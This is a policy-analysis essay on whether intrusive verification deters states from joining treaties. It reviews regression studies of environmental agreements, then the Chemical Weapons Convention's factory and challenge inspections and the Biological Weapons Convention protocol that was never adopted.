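Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested several treaty features separately. They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to deter states from joining, and expected assistance, dispute settlement procedures and a permanent secretariat to attract them.

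Their data cover 211 global environmental agreements, including protocols to earlier treaties. All were open to every country, so each had the same pool of possible members. The researchers read the texts and coded each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For example, a treaty counted as having specific obligations if it contained numerical targets. They counted how many countries had ratified each agreement by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180.

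They analysed these counts with a negative binomial model, a type of regression for counts that vary widely. The model adjusts for how many years each treaty had been open, since older treaties have had more time to gain members. It also adjusts for the treaty's subject and whether the treaty protects something that all countries share.

| Feature of the treaty | Coefficient (standard error) | Difference in ratifications | 95 percent range |
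|---|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | −0.356 (0.160) | −30.0% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | 0.056 (0.154) | +5.7% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | 0.058 (0.157) | +6.0% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | 0.254 (0.125) | +28.9% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to all members | 0.583 (0.199) | +79.1% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance to developing countries | 2.012 (0.246) | +648.2% | +362% to +1,111% |
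| Its own secretariat | −0.421 (0.200) | −34.3% | −56% to −3% |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so e (about 2.718) raised to a coefficient gives the factor by which that feature multiplies expected ratifications. For specific obligations the factor is 0.70, so a treaty with numerical targets has 30 percent fewer ratifications than an otherwise similar treaty without them. If the model predicted 20 ratifications for a treaty without targets, it would predict 14 with them. Monitoring alone would raise the 20 to about 21, and assistance to developing countries alone would raise it to about 150. The effects of several features multiply, so adding targets, monitoring and enforcement but no assistance would lower the 20 to about 16.

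The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. The last column of the table gives a range of plausible values, calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors before converting. For monitoring, the range includes zero, which is why Bernauer and colleagues report no significant effect. But it also includes a loss of more than a fifth of a treaty's members, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate deterrent effect.

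Bernauer and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with the actual number of ratifications for well-known treaties. The model predicts 145 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, which had 164, and 64 for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109. Both treaties have targets, monitoring and enforcement, and the researchers take such cases as evidence that these features together do not strongly deter ratification. But both treaties also promise assistance to developing countries, which greatly raises the predictions, so the table's coefficients are better evidence about monitoring than these examples.

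The main results hold for the 143 agreements that are not protocols. They also hold separately for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies.

### Why a later study appears to disagree

Spilker and Koubi found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. They used much of the same data as the 2013 study, which they both also helped write. The two studies differ mainly in what they measured.

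In the later study, a treaty counts as hard if it has at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. A treaty can therefore be hard without any monitoring. Of the nine examples Spilker and Koubi list, five are hard, and three of those five, including the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, have a 0 for monitoring and enforcement. In the 2013 study, the same convention has a 1 for monitoring and a 0 for enforcement. In all nine examples, the later study's combined variable is 1 only where the 2013 study has a 1 for both monitoring and enforcement.

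Spilker and Koubi also used a different unit of analysis. The 2013 study has one observation for each treaty, its total number of ratifications. Spilker and Koubi followed 160 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000 and recorded each year whether each country ratified each treaty it had not yet joined, which produced 538,036 observations. With yearly data on each country, they could account for its wealth, political system and trade, and for how many other countries had already joined the treaty. The comparison between hard and soft treaties is still based on only 220 texts, though the results also hold when they allow for links between observations of the same treaty.

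Their coefficient for hard treaties is −0.27, so the odds of ratification in a given year are almost 24 percent lower than for soft treaties. Ratification in any one year is rare, so the absolute change is small. If a country had a 1 percent chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year, its chance for a hard one would be about 0.76 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of ratification would be 18 percent for the soft treaty and 14 percent for the hard one.

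This result is consistent with the earlier finding on monitoring. If numerical targets deter states and monitoring has no effect, a measure that combines the two will still show a deterrent effect. Spilker and Koubi also tried a version that counted a treaty as hard if it had any one of the three features, and another that required all three. Both gave the same result. Their conclusion that any one of the features is enough to deter ratification is too strong, because the first version does not show which feature deterred states, and every treaty that qualifies under the second has numerical targets.

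In the later study, the odds of ratification were about a third lower in countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority than in countries that need no legislative approval. Requiring a simple majority made no clear difference. Firms or political factions that object to inspections would therefore find it easiest to block a treaty where a minority of legislators can stop it.

### Smaller studies and the effect of assistance

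Two other studies that Bellelli and colleagues survey have mixed findings on how obligations affect ratification. Von Stein (2008) found that flexible rules made ratification easier and could offset the effect of strict obligations, but she studied only two treaties, the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Leinaweaver (2012) looked at 55 regional and global agreements and found that those with precise targets tended to have more ratifications, perhaps because the targets made the commitment more credible. This is the reverse of the 2013 result. Agreements that enter into force only after enough countries have joined also tended to have more ratifications, since this rule reassures each country that it will not bear the costs almost alone.

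Bellelli and colleagues conclude that some features, including monitoring, can increase how much pollution a treaty removes without deterring members. They cite the 2013 study for this, but it supports only the claim that such features need not deter members, because it did not measure pollution.

The evidence that assistance encourages ratification is more consistent. In the 2013 study, the link between the two was strongest among the poorest countries. In theory, payments from countries that gain a lot from an agreement can bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, industrialised countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries phase out the banned chemicals. A treaty can also reserve its research or technical help for members, or impose trade penalties on non-members.

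The estimate of 648 percent probably overstates the effect of assistance. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators are most likely to promise assistance when a problem requires both rich and poor countries to join. Those treaties may attract many members for other reasons, such as diplomatic pressure. In Spilker and Koubi's analysis, assistance to developing countries raises the yearly odds of ratification by about 73 percent. The two figures measure different things, but both analyses link assistance to more ratification.

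Money can help a poor country prepare its factories for inspection or train officials to write reports, but as Coe and Vaynman's model showed, it cannot always make up for lost security.

### How a deterrent effect could escape the data

Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most monitoring in environmental treaties exists only on paper, in which case it would give states little reason to stay out. Their coding also does not distinguish weak monitoring from intrusive monitoring. The 1992 climate convention, which relies on reports that governments write and others review, is coded 1 for monitoring, just as a treaty with surprise factory visits would be. The researchers tried a finer scale but dropped it because many categories had few or no treaties and the coding became less reliable.

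Recording monitoring only as present or absent can hide opposite effects. Suppose 80 treaties require only reports, which reassure other states and raise membership by 10 percent, while 20 treaties require on-site inspections, which reduce it by 30 percent. If all 100 would otherwise have had equal membership, a researcher would find that monitoring raised membership by an average of only 2 percent, even though inspections had deterred many states.

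The data also leave out proposals that failed in negotiation. Suppose that, in a world of 100 states, strict inspections would deter 5 states from joining each of 60 draft treaties and 50 states from joining each of another 40. If negotiators foresee this and abandon those 40 drafts, the finished treaties will show an average loss of 5 members, while the average across all 100 drafts would have been 23. Negotiators dropped inspections before finishing the 1963 test ban, so its ratification record shows how many states joined a treaty without inspections, but not how many would have accepted the seven visits a year that Kennedy proposed. A later draft on biological weapons that included inspections was never adopted.

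Bernauer and colleagues give two replies. If negotiators always wrote treaties that suited almost everyone, treaties would have similar numbers of members, but the numbers vary widely. If powerful states shaped the terms to suit themselves, the results should differ between strong and weak countries, and they do not. These replies show that negotiators do not predict membership perfectly, but negotiators may still drop the inspections that states would object to most. Bernauer and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their results may understate how much monitoring deters states from joining.

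The 2013 study also counts members without weighting them by their share of the pollution. If monitoring kept out only the two largest polluters, membership would fall by two, too few for the study to detect.

Environmental inspectors who count fish, test water or check a factory's emissions would rarely see anything that helps a rival plan an attack. The studies therefore test whether states dislike monitoring because it is burdensome or limits their independence, and hardly test whether states fear exposing military secrets. Spilker and Koubi argue that members of an environmental treaty have no good way to punish a violator by breaking the treaty themselves, since extra pollution would hurt them too, and expect treaty design to matter less where members can retaliate this way, as states often can in arms control.

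### Studies of arms control and human rights

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), from a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, is the closest to a direct test on arms control. It used a database of 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. It measured intrusiveness by the number of verification mechanisms in each agreement and found no significant relationship between that number and the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

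This measure ignores states that never signed. Suppose 150 states sign a treaty without inspections and 120 of them ratify it, while 50 sign a treaty with inspections and 45 ratify. The gap between signature and ratification is 20 percent for the first treaty and 10 percent for the second, even though the second has 75 fewer members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that tougher inspections do not shrink the membership of arms control treaties, but their data cannot establish this. They suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases, such as the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

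The number of mechanisms is also a poor measure of how intrusive they are. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), produced at the same event, scores 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, but also counts whether inspections are automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The highest scores went to START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), both treaties between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

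Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements among many states have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. Negotiators may have weakened inspections to bring in more states, as the depth-versus-participation theory predicts. But the scores do not show that inspections kept START I small, since it was always meant to cover only the superpowers' arsenals. Wan and colleagues also did not compare their scores with ratification figures. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. A researcher could combine such a list with graded verification scores to check whether proposals with intrusive inspections fail more often.

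*Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* (Brender 2018) analysed 186 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that they were more likely to ratify treaties that were less burdensome to comply with. A treaty can be less burdensome because it demands little or because it involves little monitoring, so this result does not separate the two effects.

In *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, Karlas (2023) studied three treaties on weapons such as landmines and cluster bombs. He argues that states in dangerous surroundings ratify late or not at all. None of the three treaties provides for routine inspections, yet after 13 years only 110 of 197 eligible states had joined the one on cluster munitions. Many of the states outside the three treaties possess the weapons they cover, so the prohibitions alone can evidently keep many states from joining. Rivalries may also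 matter, since Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* reports that smaller powers that are rivals of a major power tend to support arms control less, though support is not the same as ratification.

Spilker and Koubi cite studies of human rights treaties by Hathaway, by Goodliffe and Hawkins, and by Cole. They summarise the studies as showing that countries are less likely to ratify a treaty if it would require them to change their behaviour, if it sets up monitoring and enforcement, or both. This wording again leaves the separate effect of monitoring unclear.

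Human rights treaties with optional monitoring allow a cleaner comparison, because a state can accept the obligations without the monitoring. The Convention against Torture of 1984 bans torture, and an optional protocol of 2002 lets international experts visit prisons. Considerably fewer states have joined the protocol than the convention, so some have accepted the ban without agreeing to the visits. Some of the difference may be due to the protocol's later date and its requirement that members also set up their own bodies to visit prisons.

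## Routine factory inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must open its chemical plants, including privately owned ones, to international inspectors. It cannot accept the ban without the inspections, whereas states can join the torture convention without joining the optional protocol that allows visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention nevertheless had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026).

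According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), four states are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Factory inspections probably explain little of why these states are outside. Egypt has long tied its membership to Israel's joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea had no diplomatic contact with the OPCW as of 2015, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*. Israel fits the transparency–security tradeoff better, because Israeli analysts have worried that a hostile neighbour could use a challenge inspection to look inside nuclear sites.

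The number of members overstates how many states took on a burden. The OPCW (2025) reported that only 88 had declared relevant plants or activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, so most members have little or nothing to inspect. But the large chemical producers also joined, including the United States, China, Germany, Japan and India. France and China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no inspections.

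### What companies must declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is a raw material for plastics and was used as a poison gas in the First World War.

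A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make carbon-based chemicals that aren't on any of the lists. These plants matter because some could switch to making weapons. The rules are stricter for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

The table gives the main thresholds and limits for the three categories that cover most of industry. Its figures come from the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (the treaty text) and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

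| Category | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

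Schedule 1 chemicals have much lower limits. Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a site can be inspected once it makes more than 100 grams.

Plants also declare less about the less dangerous chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant reports exact quantities and what it used the chemical for. A Schedule 3 plant reports only a range, so a plant that makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year declares between 200 and 1,000 tonnes. A competitor who saw the declaration would learn the plant's address and owner, but not its exact output.

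### A visit to a phosgene plant

Suppose the OPCW inspects this phosgene plant. OPCW staff choose Schedule 3 sites by a random draw, weighted by geography and what they know about each plant. They notify the government at least five days before the team reaches the site. Government officials usually accompany the inspectors; in the United States, the Department of Commerce hosts and escorts them. Plant staff open the visit with a briefing, which can take up to three hours according to the escort guide published by India's National Authority CWC.

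The inspectors then check that the plant's work matches its declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They can follow the production line from the tanks of raw material through the pipes and control equipment to storage and waste treatment. The treaty's list of areas they may inspect includes the outside of the reaction vessels, but not the inside. The inspectors see company records only if they and the government agree that this would help. They may take samples and test them on site, but a sample can go to an outside laboratory only if a question remains open and the government consents. The team must leave after 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension.

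A Schedule 2 plant has fewer ways to limit the visit. Inspectors must get access to the records they need to check that nobody has diverted the chemical, and the rules call for sampling. The first visit usually leads to a facility agreement, which settles in advance how inspectors will work at that site. Inspectors also assess how dangerous the chemicals are and how easily the equipment could make weapons, which determines how often they return. No plant in the table's three categories can receive more than two routine inspections a year.

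Several rules protect trade secrets. One allows managed access, which lets staff cover equipment and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a scheduled chemical or its breakdown products. Inspectors can then learn whether a sample contains sarin without getting a list of everything in the company's product. At an "other" facility, the host can apply managed access even to the plant under inspection.

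Inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans can be kept locked up at the plant. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose confidential information never expires. These rules address the fear that a competitor could buy secrets from inspectors, but they depend on the OPCW's ability to detect leaks.

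### How few plants inspectors reach

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 173 a year. It planned 200 for 2024 and 200 for 2025, including 130 at other chemical production facilities. Before the pandemic it had planned 241 a year. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so 200 inspections a year cover at most about 4 percent of them. At that rate the average site would be inspected once every 25 years, though Schedule 2 plants are likely to be inspected much sooner.

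The treaty also limits the number of inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and other facilities to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections, or 8 percent, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2 percent. Each plant is therefore least likely to be inspected in the countries with the largest industries, whose refusal to join would have hurt the convention most.

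Low coverage can still deter cheating if a company or government has much to lose and cannot predict the visits. With a 4 percent chance of inspection each year, a plant that broke the rules for ten years would have about a one in three chance of at least one visit. But inspectors may miss a violation, and routine inspections do not cover undeclared plants.

### How the chemical industry came to support the treaty

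American chemical companies initially had many of the fears that the convention's opponents later raised. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the US Senate in 1997 that his industry had worked hard to protect its commercial secrets. It had helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and had put them through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Industry, business support CWC*.

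Governments also held trial inspections. A negotiating record of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that drafted the convention, lists a February 1992 Australian report on a trial at a Schedule 3 or similar facility. Such trials let companies see what an inspector would learn about their processes while there was still time to change the rules.

Australia had also hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra in 1989, where the world's chemical industry backed a complete ban. IDSA (2012), an Indian research institute, considers support from industry and civil society critical to ratification in many countries. The international industry body ICCA describes the companies as partners in the negotiations. Both organizations support this cooperation, but the American record is consistent with their accounts.

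According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the Chemical Manufacturers Association had supported the convention for over a decade by 1997, and its 193 member companies had more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic chemicals. The main pharmaceutical and biotechnology associations also favoured ratification. In March 1997, a Chemical Manufacturers Association executive said senators acted surprised whenever he told them that industry supported the convention, according to another FAS page.

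Companies had a commercial reason to want their own country to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and a ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them began three years after the convention took effect. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members must get a certificate from the buyer's government that the chemicals will not be used in weapons. These rules hurt a non-member more as more of its customers join. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States stayed out.

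That was less than 2 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, and the estimate came from a lobbyist who wanted the Senate to act. The threat helps explain the industry's urgency in 1997, when the convention was about to take effect with or without the United States, but it cannot explain why the association supported a ban in the mid-1980s, years before negotiators finished the trade rules. Companies probably accepted inspectors in the first place because they had helped write the limits on inspections.

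Some businesses were unconvinced by the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned of heavy costs and said that even farms using certain fertilisers or pesticides might face inspections. The thresholds make this unlikely, and a farm that only uses a Schedule 3 chemical has nothing to declare, because only production counts for those chemicals. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, denied a claim in the Senate debate that it opposed the treaty. It said it did not expect the treaty to affect its members.

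### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

Routine inspections cannot find a hidden weapons plant, because they go only to declared sites. In April 1984 the US vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have allowed inspections of suspected sites "anywhere, anytime". The biologist Matthew Meselson later told the Senate that Bush, who had pursued the convention for more than eight years as vice president and president, deserved much of the credit for it.

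The United States risked little by offering mandatory challenge inspections while the Soviet Union was sure to refuse them. When the Soviet government accepted them in 1987, officials in Washington had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at American weapons laboratories and intelligence sites. By 1991 the United States had retreated from its offer and wanted rules that would give the host more control over what inspectors saw. Managed access became the basis of the compromise. Similarly, American officials who had proposed inspections for the missile freeze of 1964 also feared them.

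Under the final rules, a state that requests a challenge inspection must name the site and submit the information behind its suspicion. It may send an observer, but its citizens cannot serve on the inspection team. At an undeclared site, the host can delay access for several days.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
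| Within 12 hours after landing | The host starts to record vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed boundary or suggests another that includes all of it |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives the team access inside |

The host has up to five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. During that time, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and waste-water samples around the perimeter, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Once inside, they have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

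The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect national security and respect its constitution's rules on property and searches. If it closes any place to inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening there. Stelle's 1963 proposal, by contrast, let the host exclude a whole defence installation.

### The vote needed to stop a challenge inspection

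The host cannot veto a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. To do so, three quarters of all its members must vote against the inspection within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it when neither state in the dispute sits on the Council, or if nine others decline when both do. Because abstaining has the same effect as voting for the inspection, it is hard for an accused state to gather enough votes to stop it in half a day. The Council can later consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay some of the cost.

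### The exemptions that Washington kept

The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* reported that President Clinton had won over moderate Republicans by promising to withdraw if chemical weapons kept spreading and threatened American security. The Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory.

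Congress turned that condition into law in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The same law lets the president refuse any inspection he determines may threaten national security. The government was also slow to apply the treaty to companies. It published its implementing rules in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after the convention took effect.

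Under the exemption for samples, other countries must rely on American laboratories to analyse a suspicious sample from an American plant, even though the OPCW uses a network of laboratories so that no state has to trust another's chemists. The president's power to refuse an inspection is more damaging because it could keep inspectors out altogether. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, so a president who refused a valid challenge inspection would break the treaty even though American law permits the refusal.

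Other countries have some similar protection without passing their own law. At Schedule 3 and other facilities, any host can refuse to let samples go to an outside laboratory. In a challenge inspection, any host can limit access by invoking national security or its constitution, but it must still admit the inspectors and address their suspicion.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

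No member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW, although its staff hold exercises to prepare for one. There have been suspicions of violations, including by Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 1,300 tons of Syria's chemical agents, but its staff could never confirm that the declaration was complete. They also documented repeated chemical attacks after Syria joined and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

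*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines how a member could use a challenge inspection after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. No government requested one. The OPCW already had teams investigating Syria, and a country at war could plausibly say it could not keep inspectors safe at a particular site.

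Inspectors gained wider access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported that inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026 with the new government's help, and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

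The rules give governments reasons not to request an inspection. A state that requests one has to explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The accused state then has up to five days to clean the site, and if it is cheating but inspectors find nothing, it can claim they have proved its innocence. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Investigations of chemical attacks carry less of these risks, because inspectors can collect samples from victims and craters without entering the suspect's laboratories.

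Governments still prefer such routes. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. Britain also asked Sudan, which faces separate allegations, to carry out a national investigation and share the results, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

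The lack of requests may also discourage states from making one, because after almost three decades the first would look like an extreme accusation even if the evidence were modest. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent partly for this reason.

### Whether the convention refutes the tradeoff

One reading of this history is that intrusive inspections do not keep states out. The OPCW has visited factories thousands of times, so its routine inspections do take place, whereas Bernauer and colleagues feared that some environmental monitoring might exist only on paper. Companies with valuable secrets supported the treaty, and the states with the most plants joined it. This is strong evidence against the claim that states will refuse any treaty that sends inspectors into private industry.

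The convention is weaker evidence against Coe and Vaynman's argument, which concerns secrets a rival could use in a conflict, because a visit to a plastics factory reveals few of those. The ban was also easier to accept than many others. Most members had no chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of large parts of their ageing stocks. Members eventually destroyed all 72,304 tons they had declared, the last of it in the United States in July 2023.

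When the convention took effect in April 1997, 87 states had already ratified it, and none of them could have known that challenge inspections, its most intrusive provision, would go unused. States may have tolerated the convention because nobody used that provision, but the timing suggests that this isn't why they joined. The United States evidently thought challenge inspections might happen, since it gave itself a way to refuse them.

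The early members more likely accepted challenge inspections because of the delays, managed access and, in the American case, the option to refuse. Those limits would ease the tradeoff by reducing what an inspector could learn, but they would also reduce the chance of catching a cheater. It is unknown whether they would satisfy a government with foreign inspectors at the gate of a secret military site. The expectation that no one would request an inspection is a somewhat better explanation for the states that joined later, because they had seen years pass without a request.

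## The biological weapons verification protocol that was never adopted

Membership figures suggest that inspections are not the main thing that keeps states out of treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into factories, has 193 members. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and took effect 22 years earlier, in 1975, but it has 189 members, according to its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026). In July 2001 it still had only 143, according to the US government's information service, USINFO (2001).

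The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists eight states outside the treaty. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Egypt and Israel are also outside the chemical convention, which has inspectors, so they evidently have reasons for staying out that do not depend on inspectors. Comparing the two treaties gives no sign that leaving inspectors out of the biological one brought more states in, though the comparison is rough because nearly every state has joined both and the chemical one also restricts trade with non-members.

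### What the Soviet Union did as a member

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons. Its basic rule, the general purpose criterion, allows relevant material only for a permitted purpose, such as making a vaccine, and only in the types and quantities that purpose requires. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the Geneva talks, notes that the rule also covers germs nobody has discovered yet. Compliance is hard to verify because the same anthrax culture can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

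The Soviet Union helped found the convention but violated it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed germ weapons, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

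Inspectors might not have settled the matter quickly. After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found no weapons, but they saw things that made little sense for civilian research, such as chambers for testing explosions. The visit strengthened their suspicions, though they knew from the defector where to go and what to look for.

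### The draft of March 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures, and formal negotiations began in 1995. Under the negotiators' mandate, the measures were to be reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). By 2001 the working draft had grown to 343 pages, with many disputed passages in brackets. On 30 March that year the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, released a shorter text with his own compromises.

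According to NTI, an American research organisation, the protocol was mainly meant to open up sites that could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, so that they would be harder for a cheating government to misuse. It was not meant to provide the kind of proof that nuclear and chemical inspectors look for. It had four main measures.

| Measure | What would trigger it | Where | What states disputed |
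|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A regular duty of every member | Sites and activities relevant to the convention | Which sites a state had to declare |
| Randomly selected visit | Chance, with no accusation | Declared sites | Which sites were eligible, and how to share visits among countries |
| Clarification visit | Doubts that remained after consultations | Declared sites, and undeclared ones that met the requirements for declaration | Whether a state could refuse, and whether undeclared sites should count |
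| Investigation | A member's accusation | A suspect site, or the scene of an alleged attack or unusual outbreak | How members would decide whether to proceed |

The random visits would have been infrequent. The clarification visits were potentially more intrusive, because members could impose one on a state that did not offer one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. Some states opposed compulsory visits and any visits to undeclared sites, while Western states wanted both.

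The negotiators argued over two voting rules for investigations. Under a "red light" rule, like the chemical convention's, an investigation goes ahead unless enough members of a council vote to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it goes ahead only if enough of them vote for it. Suppose 15 members of a 40-member council support an investigation, 10 oppose it and 15 abstain. The investigation would go ahead under a red light rule that required three quarters of the council to stop it, but not under a green light rule that required a majority of all 40 to start it. Governments that want to avoid a quarrel tend to abstain, so the red light rule helps the accuser and the green light rule protects the accused. China, among the text's harshest critics, objected to its procedure for deciding on investigations and to its clarification visits, according to the Acronym Institute.

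### Trial visits and the drug companies

During the talks, Britain, Australia and several other countries held trial visits at laboratories, vaccine plants and drug factories. They generally reported that visitors could check a declaration while managed access protected commercial secrets. Because the hosts were willing and had nothing to hide, the trials tested how many secrets a visit would expose but not whether it would catch a cheat. In *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, Pearson (1997) argued that a stronger convention needed visits that did not start from an accusation.

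The American drug industry's main association, PhRMA, opposed routine and random visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions, under strict safeguards. The big pharmaceutical and biotechnology associations had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so they did not oppose all inspections. But a drug company had more to lose from a biological inspection. Analysing a sample of a product may reveal what it contains, but a few living cells from a production tank can be enough to regrow a strain that the company spent years developing. A company would also suffer if customers heard that inspectors were looking for germ weapons in its vaccine plant.

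### Why Washington rejected the text

On 25 July 2001 the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes would make it acceptable. In his speech, which USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces in full, he made three main objections.

The draft would not catch cheats. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. States would declare an almost random selection of their sites, and visitors would see a random selection of the declared ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives four random visits a year. Each declared site has a 2 percent chance of a random visit that year, and the other 9,800 have none. A government making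 weapons would use one of those 9,800, and other members could get access to it only if they already suspected it. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

The draft would also have exposed secrets. A drug plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. Companies could hide this information under the draft's rules, but Mahley warned that a rival government or competitor might then ask what they were hiding. A company might have to disclose the secret to answer a false accusation.

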